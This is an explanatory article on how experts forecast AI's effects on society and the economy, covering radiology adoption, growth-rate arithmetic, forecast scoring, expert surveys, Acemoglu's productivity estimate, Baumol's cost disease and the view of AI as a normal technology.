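# Expectations of AI's effects on society, from modest to radical, and how extreme scenarios are reasoned about

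## What is being predicted: capability, use and social change

Expectations of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society vary unusually widely. Some economists expect a rise in productivity so small that statisticians would struggle to detect it. Some AI researchers and company leaders expect an economy that doubles every few years, or a catastrophe. A middle view is that AI will be like electricity, which greatly changed factories and homes but took decades to do so.

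The radical outcomes have no precedent, so there is no record of how often they happen. Overstating them can lead to bad decisions, while dismissing them can leave a society unprepared for a very large change. A necessary first step in reasoning about them is to find out what each person is predicting, because two people who seem to contradict each other are often talking about different events.

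### Three stages

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates capability, deployment and social transformation. A capability exists once any AI system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when people and firms build the capability into widely used products and working routines. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. Economists call the spread of a technology into actual use "diffusion", and how long it will take for AI is one of the main points in dispute.

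Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, while economists tend to forecast economic effects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

The gap between the stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after manufacturers first adopted electric power. Software can spread faster than electrical machinery. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help organisations to adopt it. The history of electricity is therefore evidence that a long delay is possible, but it can't be used to predict the length of the delay for AI. Some effects also don't depend on wide use. An AI system with dangerous skills in biology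 or hacking can matter while very few people have access to it.

### AI that reads medical scans

Radiology, the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from X-rays and other scans, shows how far capability can run ahead of social change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, recounts, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do the job better. That was a prediction about capability with a conclusion about employment attached. (Hinton has since said that he meant image analysis only.)

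The capability half of the prediction has held up fairly well for some kinds of scan. Strong evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial whose results on missed cancers appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who had no cancer.

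The MASAI trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it supports a weaker claim than that AI can work alone. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, report that using AI in the trial also reduced screen reading by 44%. From 26 studies, they conclude that AI is justified as a second reader and sorting tool, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

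Use of AI has also spread, though unevenly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* reports that American regulators had approved 1,164 AI tools for radiology by July 2026, but describes adoption in clinics as limited. In Britain, 75% of radiology departments now use AI, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every department in the country replied.

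The radiologists' working lives have changed much less. More than half of the British departments use AI to help interpret images. Of those, 13% said AI reduced their workload, 15% said it increased their workload, and nearly three-quarters noticed no effect. The shortfall of consultant radiologists grew from 29% to 32% in a year, although the comparison is rough because the College has refined its method. In the United States, the number of active radiologists has risen by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

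*AI isn't replacing radiologists*, by Deena Mousa in Works in Progress, gives several reasons why AI has not replaced them. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a new hospital. Regulators demand far more of software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover it. Radiologists also do more than read scans. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, though a reader objected that the study's working day included meals, teaching and hands-on procedures, so the share is probably higher for a radiologist who mostly reads scans. Doctors also order more scans when scans get quicker. Imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as American hospitals switched from film to digital images.

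People sometimes conclude too much from the rising number of radiologists. Ageing populations need more scans anyway, so we cannot tell from the rise how many radiologists there would be without AI. Radiotherapy planning in Britain has gone differently, with 76% of the cancer centres that use AI to outline tumours and organs saying that it reduces their workload, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, also limits his reassurance to jobs in which AI can do some of the tasks but not all of them.

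### AGI and superintelligence

Herpfer's exception is close to what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues define it as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which resembles the wording in OpenAI's charter. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in practically every field of thought.

Other writers define AGI differently. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and they scored GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, at 57%. Some definitions require that a system set and pursue its own goals. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects, which must be at least as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, so a forecast of transformative AI is a forecast of social change.

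A date for "AGI" means little without the forecaster's definition, because the choice of definition can move the date by decades. In one 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two sound almost the same, but full automation also requires employers to use the machines.

### What a growth rate amounts to

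Economists usually measure social change by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. GDP can grow because people work more hours or firms buy more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises only when the same inputs yield more, so economists use it as the standard measure of technology's contribution to growth.

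In a hypothetical year, output grows by 2.5%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%. Economists weight labour and capital by their shares of national income, here two-thirds and one-third. The two inputs therefore account for ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 3, or about 1.7 percentage points of growth, and the remaining 0.8 is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). A boom in data-centre construction would raise GDP by adding capital even if TFP did not change, so estimates of AI's effects on GDP and on TFP are not interchangeable.

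Totals and annual rates are also easy to mix up. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that widespread adoption of AI could make world GDP 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. That total is equivalent to a little under 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Projections of economic growth with AI vary widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI-company staff and others about the American economy, and the median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year. For a world of extremely rapid AI progress, the figure was 3.5% by 2050, according to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* includes far steeper paths. In one, growth rises from about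 2% to 18% a year. Another is based on a suggestion by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade.

If an economy grows at a steady annual rate $g$ (written as a fraction, so that 2.5% is 0.025), then after $n$ years it is $(1+g)^n$ times its original size. It doubles in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years.}$$

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 18 years |
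|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 18% | 4.2 | 5.2 times | 20 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times | 112 times |

The last column shows how much the economy grows between a child's birth and adulthood. At 2.5% annual growth, the economy is somewhat richer by the time the child grows up. At 30%, it produces in about three days what it produced in a year when the child was born. Economists call growth "explosive" when it is at least about ten times faster than today's.

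Aschenbrenner went further and thought "multiple doublings a year" quite possible. Two doublings a year for a decade would multiply output about a million times, so the implications of any very high growth rate depend on how long its author expects it to last.

### Forecasts, scenarios and scores

A forecast states how likely an event is, or what value a quantity will take, by a given date, so that people can check it later. A scenario describes how a connected series of events could unfold, with or without a probability. An extreme scenario is one in which AI changes society far more, or far faster, than any earlier technology did, for better or worse. Its author may consider it unlikely but still worth planning for.

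Karger and colleagues' 2.5% is an unconditional forecast, which allows for every course AI might take. The 3.5% is a conditional forecast, which applies only if progress is extremely rapid. Quoting the 3.5% without that condition misrepresents it. Conditional probabilities can be combined into an unconditional one by weighting each by the likelihood of its condition. If someone thinks rapid progress is 30% likely, and expects mass unemployment with a probability of 40% if it comes and 5% if it does not, their unconditional probability of mass unemployment is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 15.5%. Another person could accept both conditional probabilities and reach a very different total because they think rapid progress is more or less likely.

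To score a probability forecast, researchers often use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives a bill a 90% chance of becoming law this year and Ben gives it 60%. If it passes, Ana scores 0.01 and Ben 0.16. If it fails, Ana's greater confidence results in a much worse score, 0.81 to Ben's 0.36. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25 every time. Squaring the error also encourages honest forecasts. A forecaster who believes the true chance is $q$ but announces $p$ should expect a score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p = q$.

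Averaged over many questions, such scores reveal who forecasts well. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of high accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a short time. (AI systems now do better than humans at forecasting geopolitical events, as *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) notes.)

Scoring forecasts works much less well for events without precedent. Imagine that one person gives an AI catastrophe by 2050 a probability of 1% and another gives it 5%. If no catastrophe happens by then, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025. The difference is tiny, even though the second person thought a catastrophe five times as likely, and one question cannot separate skill from luck. A good record on other subjects may not be much help in choosing between them either. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament in which superforecasters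 and specialists still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

People have to act on predictions long before they know whether those predictions are right. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez of a worry that talk of replacement will discourage medical students from entering a specialty that is already short of doctors. The training often takes five or six years, so if medical schools had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, hospitals would have fewer radiologists now. Waiting too long to act is also risky. By early 2026, some credible forecasters, including leaders of the foremost AI companies, had predicted AGI within one to four years. If they are right, institutions that wait for proof will have almost no time left to prepare.

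## How far apart the expectations are

Published estimates of what AI will add to annual economic growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point to 30 points. Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects fourteen of them, dating from March 2023 to September 2025. Ten are no higher than 1.5 points. Two more, at 2.5 and 2.8, would roughly double the US growth rate. The remaining two are 18 and 30.

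The estimates only partly divide economists from people who work on AI. Most of the low ones come from economists at universities, banks and international bodies, and the highest comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. But the estimate of 18 comes from a paper by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and his co-author Suh.

### What the numbers measure

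Cunningham lists all fourteen as "annual excess growth", but they measure different things, as eight of them show.

| Estimate | Listed as | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 | American TFP over ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | American productivity and GDP to 2035 |
| International Monetary Fund, 2025 | 0.2 | European productivity over five years |
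| OECD, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 | American TFP over ten years |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 | American labour productivity in the ten years after wide adoption |
| Bank for International Settlements, 2024 | 2.5 | GDP, if AI raises productivity growth by 1.5 points |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 | Total growth, if machines can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30 | Total growth of world product in a model |

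The choice of measure can change an estimate by half or more. The OECD's 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The Bank for International Settlements' figure could appear in the list as 1.5 or 2.5, because the bank assumed the first number and calculated the second from it.

The two largest figures are total growth rates, so they include about two or three percentage points that would have happened without AI, a small part of either figure. More importantly, both are model results that depend on particular assumptions. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, which produced the highest figure, has written "i don't personally predict 30% mean annual gdp growth" for the United States over the next ten years. Acemoglu's figure, at the low end of the range, is an upper limit for one decade.

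These figures are easy to misread because some are ten-year totals and others are annual rates. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a "25-fold difference" between Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years and Korinek's 18% a year, but that ratio compares a decade's gain with a single year's growth. Acemoglu's total comes to about 0.07 points a year. If the economy would have grown by 2% anyway, Korinek and Suh's scenario adds 16 points a year, more than 200 times as much.

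The gap is even wider over ten years. Growth of 18% a year would leave the economy about 330% larger than growth of 2% would, which is more than 450 times 0.71%. These ratios are rough because one figure is for TFP and the other for GDP, but the article still understated the disagreement by a factor of about ten.

### Capable AI and ordinary growth

Each of those estimates comes from one team. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues asked many people the same questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample was 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

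Respondents gave probabilities to three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
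- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. It did not have to be in use, and respondents could assume that regulation or habit would limit its adoption.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, AI experts 16% and the public 18%. The groups differed more on how rapid progress would affect the economy than on how likely it was. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual American economic growth in the five years to 2050.

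| Group | All things considered | If progress is rapid | 80% interval if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

(An 80% interval is the range in which a forecaster thinks the true value has an 80% chance of falling.)

The economists' overall forecast is almost exactly the recent average US growth rate of 2.4%, but it is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are near 2% for the rest of this decade and lower by 2050. Growth of 3.5% would be high for a rich country today, though the United States grew about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast was close to 30%.

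The economists expected rapid AI progress to change society considerably. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly 10 million lost jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%.

The economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, yet their median forecast is for ordinary growth of 2.5%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises their written reasons, which include slow adoption, ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. The median also needs careful reading because it can hide a small chance of very fast growth. For example, if a forecaster gives an 86% chance to growth of 2.5% and a 14% chance to growth of 20%, her median is 2.5%, the same as that of someone who is certain of 2.5%. Her average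 expectation is 0.86 × 2.5 + 0.14 × 20, or about 5%.

The typical economist in the survey thought extreme growth was much less likely than this. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance to growth above 7%. Multiplying that by a 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4% chance of both.

The 80% intervals are medians of individual answers, so they leave out the people at the edges. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast for 2050 of 10% or more if progress is rapid, and a quarter expected at least 5.5% with no condition attached. Quoting the AI experts' overall median of 3% as "what AI experts think" omits these higher forecasts.

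Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance (a measure of spread) in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 into its sources. About 84% came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to growth, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.

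That is strong evidence against Cunningham's view as a description of these economists, but the method is somewhat biased towards that result. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which is more likely appear to disagree about economics. The "rapid" scenario also has no upper limit, so one respondent may have pictured far more powerful machines than another. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed the people with the most extreme views on capability. Cunningham could still be right about the gap between economists and the heads of AI companies.

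The survey has other weaknesses. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the famous group. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

### A panel that answers every month

A single survey can't show whether people are changing their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Connacher Murphy and colleagues, describes LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute is questioning monthly for three years. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

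The median expert expected AI to be a "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity or the car, but the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them expected drugs discovered by AI to make up at least 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less.

The panel was asked what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for the state of AI. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, and the Institute incorrectly reported this early result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. A forecaster could answer 23% and still be sure that "rapid" will not come first. If she thinks it equally likely that 16% or 30% of the panel will choose "rapid", she should answer 23%, but even at 30%, one of the other two scenarios must have more votes.

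Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, pointed this out, including titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The Institute corrected the wording, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. A separate objection was that a scenario can be the "best match" without everything in it happening. The same caution applies to the 14% from Karger and colleagues' economists, which is the chance that the rapid description will fit better than the other two.

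The panel considered the three scenarios again in February 2026. In Karger and colleagues' comparison, the panel's median probability of rapid progress was 20%, against 10% in their own survey. (The 14% is the survey's average, which a few high answers pull up.) The difference between the groups may come partly from who took part and partly from the panel answering later. Although the panel thought rapid progress more likely, the two groups' growth forecasts were similar.

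Later waves asked whether the effects would be good or bad. The ninth asked about cybercrime, the decline of democracy and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The tenth asked about benefits. According to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, rapid progress could bring over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and ten more years of life expectancy. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study also didn't expect rapid progress to make Americans happier. On a scale from 0 to 10, they expected Americans' average life satisfaction in 2050 to be 6.7 overall and 6.5 with rapid progress.

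### Size, speed, value and confidence

"Modest" and "radical" can refer to how much AI will change society, how quickly, whether for better or worse, and how sure a person is of their prediction. Where someone stands on one of these is a poor guide to where they stand on the others.

| Position | Size | Speed | Good or bad | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | TFP at most 0.71% higher | Within ten years | Owners of capital gain more than workers | Offers a ceiling and avoids longer forecasts |
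| Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario | Growth of 18% a year | Full automation within 20 years | Output soars, wages fall by about 85% | One of three scenarios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | One or two years from January 2026 | Great benefits, but unemployment could reach 10–20% | High on capability, more guarded on jobs |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher, in 2014 | Superintelligence | Soon after human-level AI, itself likely by mid-century | Could threaten humanity | Likely, but not guaranteed |
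| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Human and machine intelligence merge | Mid-2040s | Humanity's destiny | Inevitable |

People most often confuse the size of AI's effects with their speed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread gradually and bring a large transformation over decades. For the next ten years, their view could imply the same low growth as the view that AI will never have much effect, so Acemoglu's estimate, which covers only ten years, can't be used to distinguish between them. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, treated size and speed separately in August 2025 when he predicted something ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution "and maybe 10 times faster".

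Korinek and Suh's scenario has the second-highest growth estimate in Cunningham's list, but it is also one of the bleakest for people who live on wages. A growth estimate alone is therefore not enough to place a scenario on the scale from good to bad.

### Where the labels fail

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sort these positions into two camps: "transformationalists", who believe that AI will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. They set aside whether the change would be good. Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he thinks the change is inevitable, and Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it is probable. The weak skeptics include Theodore Modis, who fits curves to the long history of technology, as Kurzweil does, but expects them to level off. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher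 Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

This helps describe confidence, which most accounts ignore. But "strong" means different things in the two camps. A strong transformationalist claims to know the distant future, while a strong skeptic denies that anyone can. A consistent strong skeptic therefore has no grounds for confidence that AI's effects will be small. Conditional claims are also hard to place in either camp. Fisher and Severini discuss Korinek's work in their chapter on skeptics, as part of mainstream economics, even though they note its conclusion that AGI could transform productivity. How large an effect Korinek expects depends on whether AGI arrives.

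Sarma and colleagues offer three types instead. "Scaling maximalists", such as Amodei, expect more computing power and data to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI will require new methods. "Economic skeptics" accept that AGI may come soon but expect the economy to change slowly. The other scheme leaves out this last combination, which fits many of Karger and colleagues' economists well.

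The three types don't exclude one another, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. The first two are about how to build AGI and the third is about what happens afterwards, so a person can be both a scaling maximalist and an economic skeptic. The second type is also very broad. It includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who has said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and Gary Marcus, a critic who doubts that today's methods can ever achieve it. Acemoglu, perhaps the best-known economist with a low estimate, fits none of the three well. His estimate is low partly because he expects AI to profitably take over only about 5% of tasks within ten years, which reflects doubts about both what AI will be able to do and how fast firms will adopt it.

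Expectations differ less between professions than people often assume. In the first three waves of LEAP, the Institute made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Forecasts of growth under rapid progress are an exception, with a gap between 3.5% and 5.3% in Karger and colleagues' survey. The gap is much larger between the heads of AI companies and nearly everyone else, including people who work in the industry. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median economist in the same survey expected 5% in 2030, and 6% if progress is rapid.

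## The case for modest effects

Low-end forecasts rest mainly on two arguments. Acemoglu calculated that AI will be profitable in too small a part of the economy to raise productivity much within ten years. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect much larger effects, but only over decades.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied a few quantities that researchers can measure separately. Anyone who disagrees can change a number and see what follows. The argument runs:

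1. AI could do most of the activities in 20% of American work, measured by the wages paid for it.
2. Within ten years, employers will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work, which is 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of all work.
3. Where they use AI, it will cut their total costs by 14.4% on average.
4. The economy's gain in productivity equals the share of work affected times the cost saving.
5. TFP will therefore rise by at most 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66%, in ten years.

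That is about 0.06 percentage points a year. Many accounts quote 0.71%, which comes from an earlier draft. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, discussed that draft in April 2024.

The multiplication rule comes from Hulten's theorem. Suppose a household spends £5 of every £100 on bread, and bread becomes 10% cheaper. The household is 50p better off, a gain of 0.5%. It may now buy more bread and less rice, but after a small price change this switch adds almost nothing to the gain. The economist Charles Hulten showed that the same holds for a whole economy with competitive markets, so researchers can estimate the gain without knowing how every firm and worker will adjust. The rule is accurate only for small changes.

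The 20% comes from a study in which Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judge how much of each of 19,265 work tasks AI could do. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon (2025) objects that Acemoglu misread the earlier study's scale. A score of 0.5 meant AI could do between 50% and 90% of a task, but Acemoglu took it to mean exactly 50% and left those tasks out. Including them doubles the exposed share to 40%. The objection is sound, but correcting the figure raises the ten-year gain to only 1.3%, which is still modest.

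The 23% has weaker support. It comes from a study of computer vision, which Acemoglu applied to all AI because he had no better source, though he conceded that this was "not an innocuous step". The share for language models could be much higher, because an office worker can just open a chatbot, whereas a factory that wants cameras to inspect its products may have to pay for a custom system. Acemoglu replies partly that 30% would still give a gain of only about 0.9%. He also points out that the calculation ignores the cost of reorganising. Firms have to do this before they profit from a new technology, and one study he cites put the delay at 20 years or more for digital technologies.

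The cost saving is an average from two experiments published in 2023. ChatGPT made professional writing 40% faster, and an AI assistant made customer service 14% faster, for an average of 27%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so total costs fall by 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%. This figure may be too low, because AI has improved greatly since those experiments, or too high, because researchers chose tasks that suited AI and had clear measures of success. For tasks without such measures, such as diagnosing a patient or advising a client, Acemoglu assumes a labour saving of only 7%. That is a guess, half of the customer-service result, and it lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%.

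### Which number matters most

The table changes the inputs while keeping the formula.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI saves 36% of labour costs, not 27% | 0.89% |
| AI is profitable in 30% of exposed work, not 23% | 0.87% |
| 40% of work is exposed, not 20% | 1.3% |
| AI saves all the labour costs of the work it affects | 2.5% |
| AI is profitable in all exposed work | 2.9% |
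| 40% of work is exposed, and AI is profitable in all of it | 5.8% |
| Firms use AI in all work | 14.4% |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so each input's importance depends on how far it could rise. The cost saving could not quite quadruple, because labour is only about half of costs. The share of work in which firms use AI could grow more than twentyfold from 4.6%. Acemoglu also identifies this share as the only input that could make a sizable difference.

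Even the last row is only about 1.4 percentage points a year. If AI did all work and labour cost nothing, the formula would give a gain of 53.5% over ten years, or about 4.4% a year, and the change would be far too large for Hulten's theorem to apply. No choice of inputs can produce growth of 18% or 30% a year. The calculation is therefore not evidence against explosive growth, because it has no term for anything that could cause such growth.

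### Later users of the method

Arnon combines the 40% exposure with the original 23% and lets the labour saving rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. The timetable for adoption is based on how computers, the internet and cloud services spread through workplaces. In this projection, TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The boost to annual TFP growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then shrinks as firms run out of profitable new uses. AI makes the economy permanently larger, but growth returns almost to its old rate.

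Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate larger gains. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues expect AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity in the United States and Britain. For Italy and Japan, where finance and software are a smaller part of the economy, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The low figures are for AI spreading as slowly as electricity did, and the high figures are for it spreading as fast as mobile phones. For comparison, computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the boom of the mid-1990s.

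These figures have to be expressed as TFP to be compared with Acemoglu's. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) put the American range at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year, about five to eleven times his estimate. Two choices explain much of the gap. The OECD economists expect 30% to 60% of American firms to use AI in their core work by 2034. They also assume an average gain of 30% and count all of it towards TFP, reasoning that a worker who finishes sooner also frees up the computer and the office, while Acemoglu counts only the labour part.

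Estimates based on how people use AI can be higher still. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the AI company Anthropic applied the same framework to usage records for its model, Claude, and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. People mostly use Claude for work it is good at, so the time they save is probably a poor guide to savings in the rest of the economy.

Official forecasters have stayed near the bottom of the range. Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget* reports that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for American lawmakers, expected AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Acemoglu has not raised his estimate either. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives it as about 0.55% over the decade.

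### New products and faster science

The calculation covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work. Acemoglu acknowledges that AI could also create new tasks and products, which could raise productivity more than the cost savings do. He leaves useful new tasks out of the estimate because he doubts that AI researchers are trying to create them.

Acemoglu does consider harmful new tasks, such as manipulative advertising and cyberattacks. In one experiment, students would have paid an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram, but also $19 a month for everyone they knew, themselves included, to be off the apps. Extending that ratio to other harmful uses, he calculates that AI could appear to raise GDP by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls the calculation very speculative, but it does show that adding the missing products would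 not necessarily make AI look more beneficial.

Faster science is a more serious omission. Acemoglu accepts that AI could have revolutionary effects by changing how research works, but leaves this out because large advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". A reader can accept every number in the calculation and still reject the conclusion by disagreeing with that judgement, made in 2024. Arnon notes that the Penn Wharton projection also leaves out new products and AI's effect on innovation.

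### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why very large productivity gains in some kinds of work can still produce modest economic growth overall.

In a hypothetical town, 100 workers produce only reports and home-care visits. Each worker can complete one report or one visit a day, and residents want equal numbers of both, so 50 workers write 50 reports and the other 50 make 50 visits. AI then makes report-writing ten times as productive. About 9 workers can now write all the reports residents want, and the other 91 become carers, so the town gets about 91 of each. Productivity in report-writing has risen by 900%, but total output has risen by only 82%.

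A second tenfold improvement would add just 9%. However good AI became at writing reports, the town could never have more than 100 visits a day, because it has only 100 people.

The "disease" is the rise in the relative price of work that AI hasn't improved. Wages in the two jobs have to stay roughly equal, or nobody would do the worse-paid one, so a care visit that used to cost as much as one report now costs as much as ten, although carers work exactly as they did before. Care now takes up 91% of the town's spending, up from half. The part of the economy that AI improved is now small, so further improvements there matter less.

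In reality, people can switch towards whatever gets cheaper, which weakens the effect. To estimate wages, Acemoglu assumes that when a task becomes 10% cheaper than others, the economy uses only about 5% more of it relative to them. With that assumption, the limit in the example is four times the town's original output instead of twice.

The same reasoning applies within a single job. If radiologists spend 36% of their time reading scans, as in the study of three hospitals, then software that read every scan instantly would let each of them do at most 56% more work.

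Baumol's argument depends on there being some valuable work that machines can't do. If robots could also make the care visits, the number of people in the town would no longer limit its output. Acemoglu accepts a version of this point. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains are possible, but "we really, really need something close to AGI for that", and he doubts that AGI is near. His disagreement with people who expect explosive growth is therefore partly about how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything.

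### AI as normal technology

The second argument for modest effects is meant to hold even if AI improves quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word leaves room for enormous changes. Their reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. A new AI method changes society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt.
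2. Each stage takes time, mostly for reasons outside the technology, so better AI does not remove the delay.
3. Where mistakes are costly, concern for safety slows progress further.
4. AI will not become so much more capable than people with good tools that these limits stop mattering.
5. AI will therefore transform society over decades.

Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of the stages. Language models are a method, and a code editor with AI built in is a product. Early adoption happens when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes later, perhaps when highly personalised software is common.

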